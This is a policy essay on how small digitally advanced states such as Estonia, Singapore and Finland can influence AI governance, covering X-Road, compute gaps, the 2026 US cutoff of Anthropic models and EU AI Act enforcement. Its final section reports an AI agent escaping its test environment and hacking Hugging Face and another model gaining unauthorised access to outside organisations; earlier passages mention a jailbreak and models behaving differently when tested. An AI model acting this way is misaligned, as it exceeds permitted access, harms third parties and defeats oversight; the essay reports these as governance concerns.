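# What small digitally advanced states can contribute to governing advanced AI

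## Which states these are, and what governing advanced AI involves

Small digitally advanced states are countries with few people and mature digital public services, where no company or laboratory trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. Estonia, Singapore and Finland are the usual examples. Their agencies and firms use advanced AI, so they have a stake in how the world governs it. Nearly all the companies that build it are in the United States and China, so these states have sought influence through European Union law, technical standards, model testing, domestic regulatory experiments, scientific meetings, cyber diplomacy and coalitions, and by chairing international talks.

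A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The developer trains a model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Estonia's tax office can be a deployer, though Estonia has no frontier developers.

The states covered here have a small population, mature digital government and no frontier AI developer. Population is the loosest of these three tests. In *Small states, great power?* (2017), the international relations scholar Tom Long found no agreed definition of a small state. Some studies have included Turkey and Spain, while others looked only at island microstates. A ceiling of about ten million people is arbitrary but workable. Digital government counts as mature when residents can prove who they are online and agencies fetch records from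 each other instead of sending the resident to collect them. A state can build AI models and still meet the third test if it has no developer at the frontier. Singapore meets it, even though its research agency A*STAR built a regional model called MERaLiON with Microsoft, as RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) records.

Estonia has 1.3 million people. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists Estonia's digital foundations as secure digital identity, data exchange between agencies and digital payments. By late 2024 residents could reportedly complete every state service online, including divorce, according to Portulans Institute's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026). Singapore, with about six million people, ranks third on the institute's Network Readiness Index for 2025, and Estonia ranks thirteenth.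 These rankings deserve some suspicion, and the institute itself warns that indicators scaled by population or GDP can make small economies look stronger than they are. Finland, with about 5.6 million people, runs its national data exchange on software it develops with Estonia and Iceland.

The three states differ more in computing power. Finland hosts LUMI, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, and installed a much smaller national machine, Roihu, in 2026. Singapore has two national supercomputers and over 70 data centres. Estonian researchers get time on LUMI through a consortium, as UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026) explains.

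Denmark, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Iceland and New Zealand are comparable cases. Denmark belongs to the consortium behind the LUMI supercomputer, and Switzerland hosts its own, Alps. Estonia, Finland, Denmark and Luxembourg vote on EU law, while Singapore, Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland do not. Iceland still adopts much of EU law through the European Economic Area.

### One request for an address

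The best-known part of Estonia's digital government is X-Road, the data exchange layer that has connected the country's public and private databases since 2001. For example, if a benefits office needs an applicant's registered address, its case system fetches it from the population register instead of the office asking the applicant. The software company Nortal also uses this example.

Digital identity is used before X-Road. To file the claim, the applicant logged in with a state-issued digital identity, a card or phone holding a secret cryptographic key that a PIN unlocks, and then signed the claim with a second PIN. The official logs in the same way, so the case system can identify the person using it by name. The register finds the applicant's record using their personal code, a number unique to each resident.

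The case system then hands the request to the office's Security Server, a gateway that connects each member organisation to X-Road. From there, the X-Road documentation sets out the sequence:

1. The office's Security Server signs the request with the organisation's key, logs it and sends it over an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity.
2. The register's Security Server verifies the request, logs it and passes it to the register. The register's owner decides which organisations may use the service at all.
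3. The register looks up the address and returns it to its own Security Server, which signs and logs the answer and sends it back.
4. The office's Security Server verifies and logs the answer, and the address appears in the case system.

If any check fails, the exchange stops and the case system gets an error message. No central broker handles the data. A central server keeps the list of members, but the network can run for hours or days without it.

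Each side keeps a signed, time-stamped log of the exchange, so neither can plausibly deny it, and a court can take the logs as evidence. If the register has joined the data tracker on the state portal, the applicant can see there when the benefits office looked up the address.

X-Road checks only the organisation sending a request, so that organisation has to know which of its staff sent it and why. An official with proper access but an improper motive passes every check, and only someone who reads the log afterwards will notice the misuse. The logs are also sensitive because, according to X-Road's security documentation, they hold the full content of messages in plain text by default, although administrators can encrypt them or leave the content out.

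### What running this teaches, and what it does not

A government that has operated such a system for 25 years knows how to issue identities, how to decide which agency may see which record, and how to keep evidence that will hold up in a dispute. It also learns quickly from mistakes. The Portulans Institute says this is because a small population reaches wide adoption sooner, so faults surface early, and because complaints pass through fewer layers before they reach someone who can act. These skills carry over to the use of AI in public services. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, needs an identity, permissions and a log much as an official does, and Estonia's identity codes for AI agents start from this premise.

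Understanding a frontier model requires different work from checking a system like X-Road, whose specification defines a valid request and lets anyone check whether the software conforms. No such specification exists for what a frontier model will do, so the developer trains it on vast amounts of data and then tests it to find out. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), these tests are unreliable because a model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Government experts also mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Even a perfect access log of an agent's past actions would not show what the same model would do with different instructions.

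The panel concluded that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI and adapt their rules to it. Governments with good digital services can also lack these staff, because the people who keep a population register running can rarely design an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

### The compute gap

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, working together for weeks or months. The United Nations panel estimated that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. The estimate leaves out secret clusters, but no plausible number of them would give Estonia or Singapore a large share of the total. Also in 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions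 35, and the rest of the world 13.

LUMI illustrates the gap for a country that has invested seriously. Its *GPU nodes* page lists 2,978 nodes in the main partition with four AMD graphics chips each, or 11,912 chips in all. In June 2026 LUMI ranked eleventh on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. But the list ranks machines by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, and most operators of commercial AI data centres never submit them.

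A fairer comparison measures computing capacity in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit common in AI. LUMI has about 4,600 H100 equivalents, based on the manufacturers' peak figures for the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI training. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached about 1,019,000 on November 1, 2026, some 220 times as many. LUMI also uses far less electricity. It drew 7.1 megawatts in the test recorded in TOP500's *LUMI* entry, while the largest AI data centre can draw about 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Power understates the difference in computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

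On August 31, 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026), the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, announced a €387.8 million contract for LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, funded half by the EU and half by a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. It should reach users in 2027 with ten times LUMI's AI capacity. Although this is a large step for the six countries, it is small relative to the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. Because LUMI dates from 2023, the distance to the frontier will have grown by the time LUMI-AI opens.

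LUMI is still useful. LUMI (2026) reports that the machine has supported more than 4,600 projects, and over half of its computing has gone to AI research and innovation. Researchers can use a machine of this size to train modest models, adapt larger ones and study any model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are free to download. They can also test how such models behave in Finnish or Estonian. This matters for safety because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text, according to the UN panel. But researchers cannot use LUMI to train a competitor to the leading American models, and a government needs the developer's permission to access a closed model's weights, however many chips it has.

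### The work of governing advanced AI

"AI governance" covers at least five jobs, and a state may be well placed for one and hopeless at another.

Setting duties means deciding what developers and deployers must do and what happens if they don't. The EU's AI Act is the main example. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, while the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Duties are effective only if the lawmaker can enforce them against the company, usually because the company wants to sell in that market, and a company can easily leave a market of 1.3 million people.

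Testing models before and after release takes expert staff, computing power and, above all, access to the models. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and all of these agreements depend on the developers' consent.

Incident reporting covers problems that arise once a system is in use. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep independent incident databases. Incident reporting may be the job closest to what digital governments already do well, because it depends on logs, clear responsibility and a habit of investigating faults.

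Checking compliance is harder. It means comparing what a developer did with what it promised or what the law required. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel notes that the developers define those thresholds themselves and that no outsider verifies them.

Governing advanced AI also involves limits that states agree among themselves, for instance on uses that no government should permit. A small state has a formal advantage in a UN forum, because its vote counts as much as China's. All 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they did not adopt binding limits.

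### Where a small state's influence can come from

Long's later book, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022), keeps the same three categories. A small state can draw on an asset of its own, which Long calls particular-intrinsic power, on its relationship with a great power (derivative power), or on joint action with other states that are not great powers (collective power).

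Long argues that an intrinsic asset, such as Panama's canal, becomes power only when its owner can grant or withhold it in pursuit of some goal. X-Road does badly by this standard because it is free, open-source software that Estonia cannot threaten to take away from anyone. Estonia does have a reputation and people whose advice others want. These are worth having but give it little leverage, the ability to make another actor behave differently because that actor would lose something by refusing. RSIS makes a bolder case for Singapore, arguing that if a state hosts enough data centres and undersea cables, coercing it would harm whoever tried. That may be right, but where a foreign company owns the data centre, the host and the company depend on each other, and it is not obvious who would lose more from a quarrel.

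Derivative power means persuading a larger state to act. The effect can be great because the larger state applies the pressure, but it is usually limited to a single issue, and the small state gives up control over what happens next. The small state's influence is also hard to demonstrate, because the larger state may have intended to act that way anyway.

Collective power works through votes, coalitions and the rules of institutions. Long expects it to do little in the short run against a great power whose fundamental interests are at stake. It works better where larger states are still undecided, as they are on parts of AI governance in 2026, though on fewer each year. Writing in 2017, Long opened by calling it a good moment in history to be a small state, citing open trade and respect for international norms. His categories are still useful without that optimism, but small states may not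 get the results he expected.

Sorting a channel into one of Long's categories shows where its influence might come from. To judge whether it has any influence, we also need to know whom it reaches, whether they can refuse, and whether anyone has changed their behaviour.

Long borrows the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise have done, and the questions follow from it. Reach matters because a rule for deployers in Tallinn may never affect a developer in San Francisco. The possibility of refusal separates binding law, which carries duties and penalties, from soft law, the guidance, principles and codes that an actor may decline to follow. The question about behaviour requires comparing what an actor does with what it would have done otherwise, since a developer that signs a code describing its existing practice has not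 changed its behaviour.

Whether a measure is binding does not determine whether states act on it. Antigua and Barbuda took the United States to the World Trade Organization over online gambling and won at every level. The ruling was binding and applied to the right party, but the United States kept its market closed to Antiguan operators for years afterwards. By contrast, Finland and Iceland adopted X-Road although no state was required to.

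## Depending on frontier models that another government can cut off

Small digitally advanced states are customers of the frontier model developers they want to influence. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off a foreign customer's best models overnight. The models belonged to Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, and the dispute over who could use them ran from April to July.

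### From April to July 2026

In early April Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Attackers would value that skill as much as defenders, so the company did not release the model publicly. Partners in the programme, named Project Glasswing, were to scan and repair their own code first. Ngui, Wee and Li (2026) reported for Reuters that JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner and that four other large American banks had the model or were testing it, while banks in Singapore were tightening their checks on AI tools. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, no company outside the United States had publicly joined by May. The White House had blocked Anthropic's plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations, citing national security and scarce computing power.

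On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose partners because an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours big countries and global software suppliers over systems like Estonia's population register. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India* named India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Anthropic's announcement gave no list, so an organisation in Singapore, Estonia or Finland may also have been included.

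In early June, Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model. It limited Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, to invited organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos as well, after weeks of negotiation.

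The EU lost access within days. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods from leaving the country. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not demand a general shutdown. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too.

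Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but still barred Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). There were more than 100 partners, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all were American. The department lifted the directive entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again to public users worldwide on July 1.

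Foreign access to Mythos took longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 by September 10 (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*) and was testing it (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*). On October 14, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore on evaluating its models. That day, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Organisations there can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, like organisations anywhere else.

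| Stage in 2026 | Singapore | Estonia and Finland |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Government had no Mythos access and knew of no local bank that did | No publicly named partner |
| June 2 | Not among the seven countries named in the press | Not among the seven; Anthropic offered access to the EU |
| June 12 | Lost Fable 5, kept older models | Lost Fable 5, kept older models; EU lost Mythos |
| June 26 | No change | No change |
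| July 1 | Fable 5 returned | Fable 5 returned |
| September and October | Organisations could apply for Mythos-class access | The same, and ENISA had Mythos 5 |

Estonia and Finland will presumably hear what ENISA finds, but that is less useful than being able to test the model on their own systems.

### What Singapore told its parliament

On May 5, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and does not assume it will always get frontier models early (MDDI, 2026). Because the government could not test Mythos, it judged the danger from published evaluations, threat intelligence, and its contacts with AI companies and with partners who had the model.

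Tan also played down the importance of Mythos, describing it as one point on a continuum because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable cyber capabilities and was easier to get. He expected open models to catch up within months. The government was nevertheless building its own AI tools for cyber defence to avoid depending on any one outside party. That same day, its cybersecurity agency was writing to the boards of all critical infrastructure owners to ask for a review of their defences.

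After the June directive, Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked whether Singapore needs continued frontier access, how the government would secure it, and how far behind the frontier would be acceptable. MDDI (2026) replied in writing on July 7 that frontier models help with specific tasks such as advanced research and cybersecurity, which make up a small proportion of demand, and that capable models are already available for most uses in industry, government and research. The ministry expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access for the foreseeable future, and wants to make the most of what remains open. It plans to buy from several providers and argue for an open AI ecosystem in international forums, but it did not say how large a lag it would accept.

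The claim about demand is plausible, since an agency that uses AI to summarise letters does not need the best model. But share of demand is a poor measure of what the country stands to lose, because the small remainder includes cybersecurity. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about countries without frontier AI, argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that no fixed standard is good enough for cybersecurity, because how capable a defender's model must be depends on the attacker's model.

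Using several providers protects Singapore against a technical failure or a dispute with one company, but much less against a US government cutoff if the providers are American. In the same month as the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. Chinese models with downloadable weights are the obvious alternative, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy on a ministry's own servers. ORF Middle East reports that in the spring the US government's testers put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and that it costs roughly a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. The buyer still cannot inspect the training data or rule out a hidden backdoor, and ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to scrutinize countries more closely if their firms adopt such models widely.

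### Reactions in Finland and the EU

European politicians took the loss less calmly. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe cannot keep building its technology on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Britain and Singapore. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both reactions.

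On June 3, nine days before the directive, the European Commission proposed measures that include tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The world's largest AI data centre triples in size in about 11 months at the pace Epoch AI has measured. The Commission has not settled how to pay for the package, and its strong sovereignty standard would cover only about a tenth of cloud contracts. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe would do better to develop smaller, more efficient models. If those trail the frontier by only a few percentage points, she doubts that an all-out race is worth it. Her suggestion suits Finland and Estonia, whose researchers can train modest models on LUMI, but it would not solve the cyber problem.

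### How dependence weakens a state that wants rules

Suppose Estonia required outside tests before anyone could sell a frontier model there. The developer could easily leave such a small market, so Estonia would have to weigh the benefit of the tests against the loss of the model. That loss would be more disruptive as more agencies and firms built their work around the model, while the developer's income from Estonia would remain small.

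Singaporeans use Claude nearly six times as much as the country's population would predict, according to Anthropic's own index, which Koh cites. In effect, Singapore is as large a market for Anthropic as an average country of about 35 million people. This heavy use makes Singapore a more valuable customer, but it also means the country would lose more if its access were cut off.

The developer's home government can also take its side in disputes over regulation. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects any frontier developer that finds a European rule too burdensome to enlist the US administration against it. Washington could then retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and European security. The last two matter greatly to Estonia and Finland, which both border Russia.

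Another government can apply pressure without cutting off access. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, a country that dominates the AI economy would rarely stop supply outright and would more often adjust it, as big oil producers have done. A delayed approval or a later place in the queue would be enough, because officials waiting for access have a reason to avoid a fight over rules, even if nobody has threatened them.

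There is little evidence that this has already changed any rule. The June directive came out of a security dispute between Anthropic and Washington and had nothing to do with foreign regulation. The EU was negotiating for access to Mythos while its AI Act placed duties on Anthropic, but Chatham House reports no concession on those duties in return. The directive showed that the United States is able and willing to cut off its allies at a few hours' notice. Whether it would do so to win an argument about regulation remains open.

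### What could a small state offer in exchange?

Leicht advises trading something for access. An asset's value in such a trade depends largely on how quickly the other side could replace it.

Data centres are the asset he recommends most. A country offers sites, electricity, money or political tolerance for American-owned centres in return for assured access to the models that run on them. Before construction, a developer can replace one willing host with another, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates are already hosting projects with OpenAI. The host gains leverage once the chips are running, because replacing the site would probably take a year or more. That leverage shrinks as developers build larger sites elsewhere.

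Leicht thinks the United States would find such a bargain hard to break, because breaking it would mean giving up computing power it had already paid for. The June directive casts doubt on that because it applied to foreigners wherever they were. Finns could have lost access to a model running in Finland while Americans kept using it over the internet. The host could do damage only by shutting the site down, and few investors would build there afterwards.

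Undersea cables, which RSIS counts among Singapore's protections, take years to plan and lay, so they do well on this test. But Singapore could hardly use them against one American company without disrupting the banks and neighbouring countries that share them, and its business as a hub depends on never doing so. So although cables may protect Singapore from attack, they won't help it negotiate a better contract with a developer.

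**Neutrality** could matter if the United States and China ever want to check each other's promises. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because outsiders cannot see inside AI systems, authority shifts to whoever audits and certifies them. Capable states between the two powers could gain influence by doing that work. Of the three states, only Singapore is a serious candidate, since Estonia and Finland belong to NATO. Another neutral country could host a meeting within months but would need years to earn a reputation for fair audits.

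Singapore could lose its own reputation much faster, because either China or the United States can decide to stop trusting it. In April China ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. ORF Middle East reads the order as a sign that relocating there no longer puts a Chinese-developed model beyond Beijing's reach. AI Frontiers notes that American officials may also suspect countries in Southeast Asia of letting smuggled chips through to China.

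**Skilled testers** are scarce, and developers want them. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore agreed with Microsoft to work on testing frontier models on June 12, only hours before the American directive. At the October signing, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said that when the company trains a new model, nobody really knows what it can do. A good testing team takes years to build, but the developer already has several to choose from. American and British government testers and private organisations all helped to attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. Singapore's testers would be hardest to replace on Southeast Asian languages. But they need access to the model to show their value, and in May they did not have it.

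**Trusted deployment** means being a customer whose approval impresses others. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, use Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to build and maintain public services. This is good advertising for Anthropic and may also show the company how its models perform in a demanding administration. But Anthropic could find another showcase within months, while GovTech might need longer to move its work to a different product. Ending the arrangement would therefore probably hurt GovTech more.

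A small state could also try to secure access by investing in the developer, and Singapore has more money to do so than most. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, two months before the Mythos release. As of May, GIC's very large shareholding had not given the government access to the model, though the fund invests for returns and may never have asked for anything else.

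None of the three states has anything as hard to replace as Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory or Taiwanese chips, Leicht's examples of strong positions. He concedes that even these positions will not last forever, but they give their owners time and resources to prepare for what comes next.

### Should these states stop trying to constrain the frontier?

Leicht goes further than recommending trades and, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, tells AI safety advocates to stop using AI middle powers to constrain how American and Chinese companies build their models. These middle powers are the states and blocs outside the United States and China that have some influence but no frontier developer.

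He thinks such attempts fail. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and the United Nations cannot impose limits that a great power rejects. Rules that work through a consumer market had their best chance when few politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and that time has passed. He also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and a government that uses its scarce leverage on the world's behalf loses support at home. Advocates known for such campaigns then have less influence on other questions where they could have been useful.

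Those other questions are about protecting people from AI that their own country does not control. Leicht expects criminals to use AI against rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare. He also fears that income will move from local workers to American companies that their country cannot tax. A country can work on its defences and its economy without anyone's permission.

Leicht and Ball (2026), the latter of whom has advised the White House on AI, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This ought to suit Estonia and Singapore, which have spent decades adapting digital technology to government. They also list what such countries have yet to work out: how to guarantee access to imported models, how to reform the public sector, which economic bottleneck to occupy, and how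 to support citizens when income moves to capital and abroad. They warn against waiting for a home-grown solution that never arrives.

Four months after the paper came out, the June directive made the question of access much harder. Leicht spoke to Reed on June 19, while Fable was still off. He said that middle powers could be certain of not being cut off only if they had a frontier model of their own, and that every other strategy is a bet. He estimated that building one would cost about $500 billion over four years, shared among allies, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The project would need around 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which Washington could refuse to export, and he does not expect the project to happen. He prefers closer integration with the American supply chain, but that relies on the same government that had just withdrawn the models.

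Leicht's case is strongest against a small state that tries to bind a frontier developer with its own law. It is weaker against arrangements that developers join voluntarily, such as joint testing, because these require little leverage. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models an effective tool, and doubts only that the EU could enforce it once its requirements began to hurt.

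*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, agrees with Leicht about the danger but recommends bargaining harder. It questions why middle powers should keep sending AI chips to the United States, or supporting it diplomatically and militarily, if it denies them its best models. It argues that they should be willing to switch sides if China offers access and the United States does not. It also recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and keep as much economic and military power as they can. They would later use that power to make sure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, refuses to help either great power crush them.

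Estonia and Finland could not credibly threaten to turn to China, because they rely on the United States for their defence, and they do not supply the chips. In a coalition they would add votes and benefit from terms that larger members had won. The EU's talks with Anthropic are a modest example. They ended with ENISA testing Mythos 5, and Estonia probably would not have got that far alone. But each member of a coalition gains by defecting, as Leicht says of more drastic plans. Washington can offer a country a separate deal, for instance through Pax Silica, its alliance for secure chip supply chains. A state that already has access then has less reason to hold out for the others.

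Anthonio Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria, objects that Leicht's choice between global governance and national interest assumes a country already has a say in global governance. A country with almost nobody in the meetings where others write the rules has to get people into them first. Oladimeji also denies that the two aims compete, because a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect people at home and contribute usefully to negotiations at the ITU.

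Estonia, Finland and Singapore already have seats, so the first objection matters less to them. The second, Leicht's worry about dividing scarce talent, matters a good deal, but it depends on checking models and writing standards being separate careers. In a small country, the people who check a model for the national banks may also help write an international test standard, and checking models prepares them for that work.

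## Binding rules on developers through the European Union

As EU members, Estonia and Finland help make the AI Act, which binds frontier developers. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trains the model, so a developer can avoid the Act only by giving up a market of about 450 million people. Singapore, which is outside the EU, lacks the leverage that a market of this size provides.

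### One compliance bill, four markets

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns €5 a year per resident after running costs, and that a law requiring outside tests and reports would cost it €50 million a year. If the developer cares only about profit, it will obey the law in a market of more than ten million people and leave a smaller one.

| Market | Residents | Income per year | Left after compliance | Developer's choice |
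|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.3 million | €6.5 million | −€43.5 million | Leave |
| Finland | 5.6 million | €28 million | −€22 million | Leave |
| Singapore | 6 million | €30 million | −€20 million | Leave |
| Whole EU | 450 million | €2,250 million | €2,200 million | Comply |

The cost of compliance is the same everywhere because the developer tests a model once, however many people use it. That cost would be about 2% of the developer's income from the EU, but nearly eight times its income from Estonia.

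The table leaves out fines, which matter only to a company that stays. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, twelve times the hypothetical compliance cost, so complying is much cheaper than breaking the law. Estonia could set the same maximum in its own law, but leaving would still be the developer's cheapest option.

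Reputation could keep a developer in a market where it loses money, especially if it hopes to sell to other governments. It could also push the developer to leave, because giving in to Estonia would invite twenty other countries to write their own rules. Average income per resident is misleading too. If income followed use, Singapore, with its heavy use of Claude, would count as 35 million residents and bring in €175 million, giving the developer good reason to stay. The table also leaves out retaliation, such as the American response on tariffs and security that Leicht warns about, because it would harm the state rather than the developer.

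The result changes most when the developer already meets the same duties elsewhere. Once it has tested a model for the EU, sending the same reports to Singapore might cost €2 million instead of €50 million, so it would probably stay. Singapore would gain information, but the developer would be doing nothing new to make its model safer. A small country can therefore copy an existing rule much more easily than it can introduce a new one.

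### What the Act requires of model developers

Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, adds that developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

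The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. LUMI would need about two months to do that many if it ran nothing else and sustained 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. The threshold is therefore well below the computation used to train the most advanced models of 2026. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, since better methods get more capability from the same number, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold to the group.

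The Act gives little detail on what counts as an adequate test or safeguard. A code of practice provides more, and its safety chapter covers risks such as loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. A developer may use the code to show that it complies with the Act. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and that none exists yet for general-purpose models.

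### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the European Commission could ask developers questions but not punish them. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand information and access to a model, to order measures that reduce a risk, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement, and the Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice".

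Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

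The Commission had two incidents from the summer to ask about. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has not named the companies that received requests, but she has said that one subject of the requests is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

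On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). So far it has only asked more questions. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, but the Commission had announced none of these by late November.

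Its legal position is also uncertain. The Act exempts models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It separately exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that an agent escaping during a test is therefore outside the law. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. The first exemption seems unlikely to cover a model that its maker intends to sell. The second is a more serious obstacle to applying the Act, though it shouldn't protect a developer whose model was already on sale when the test went wrong. Under a recital to the Act, developers are also expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life.

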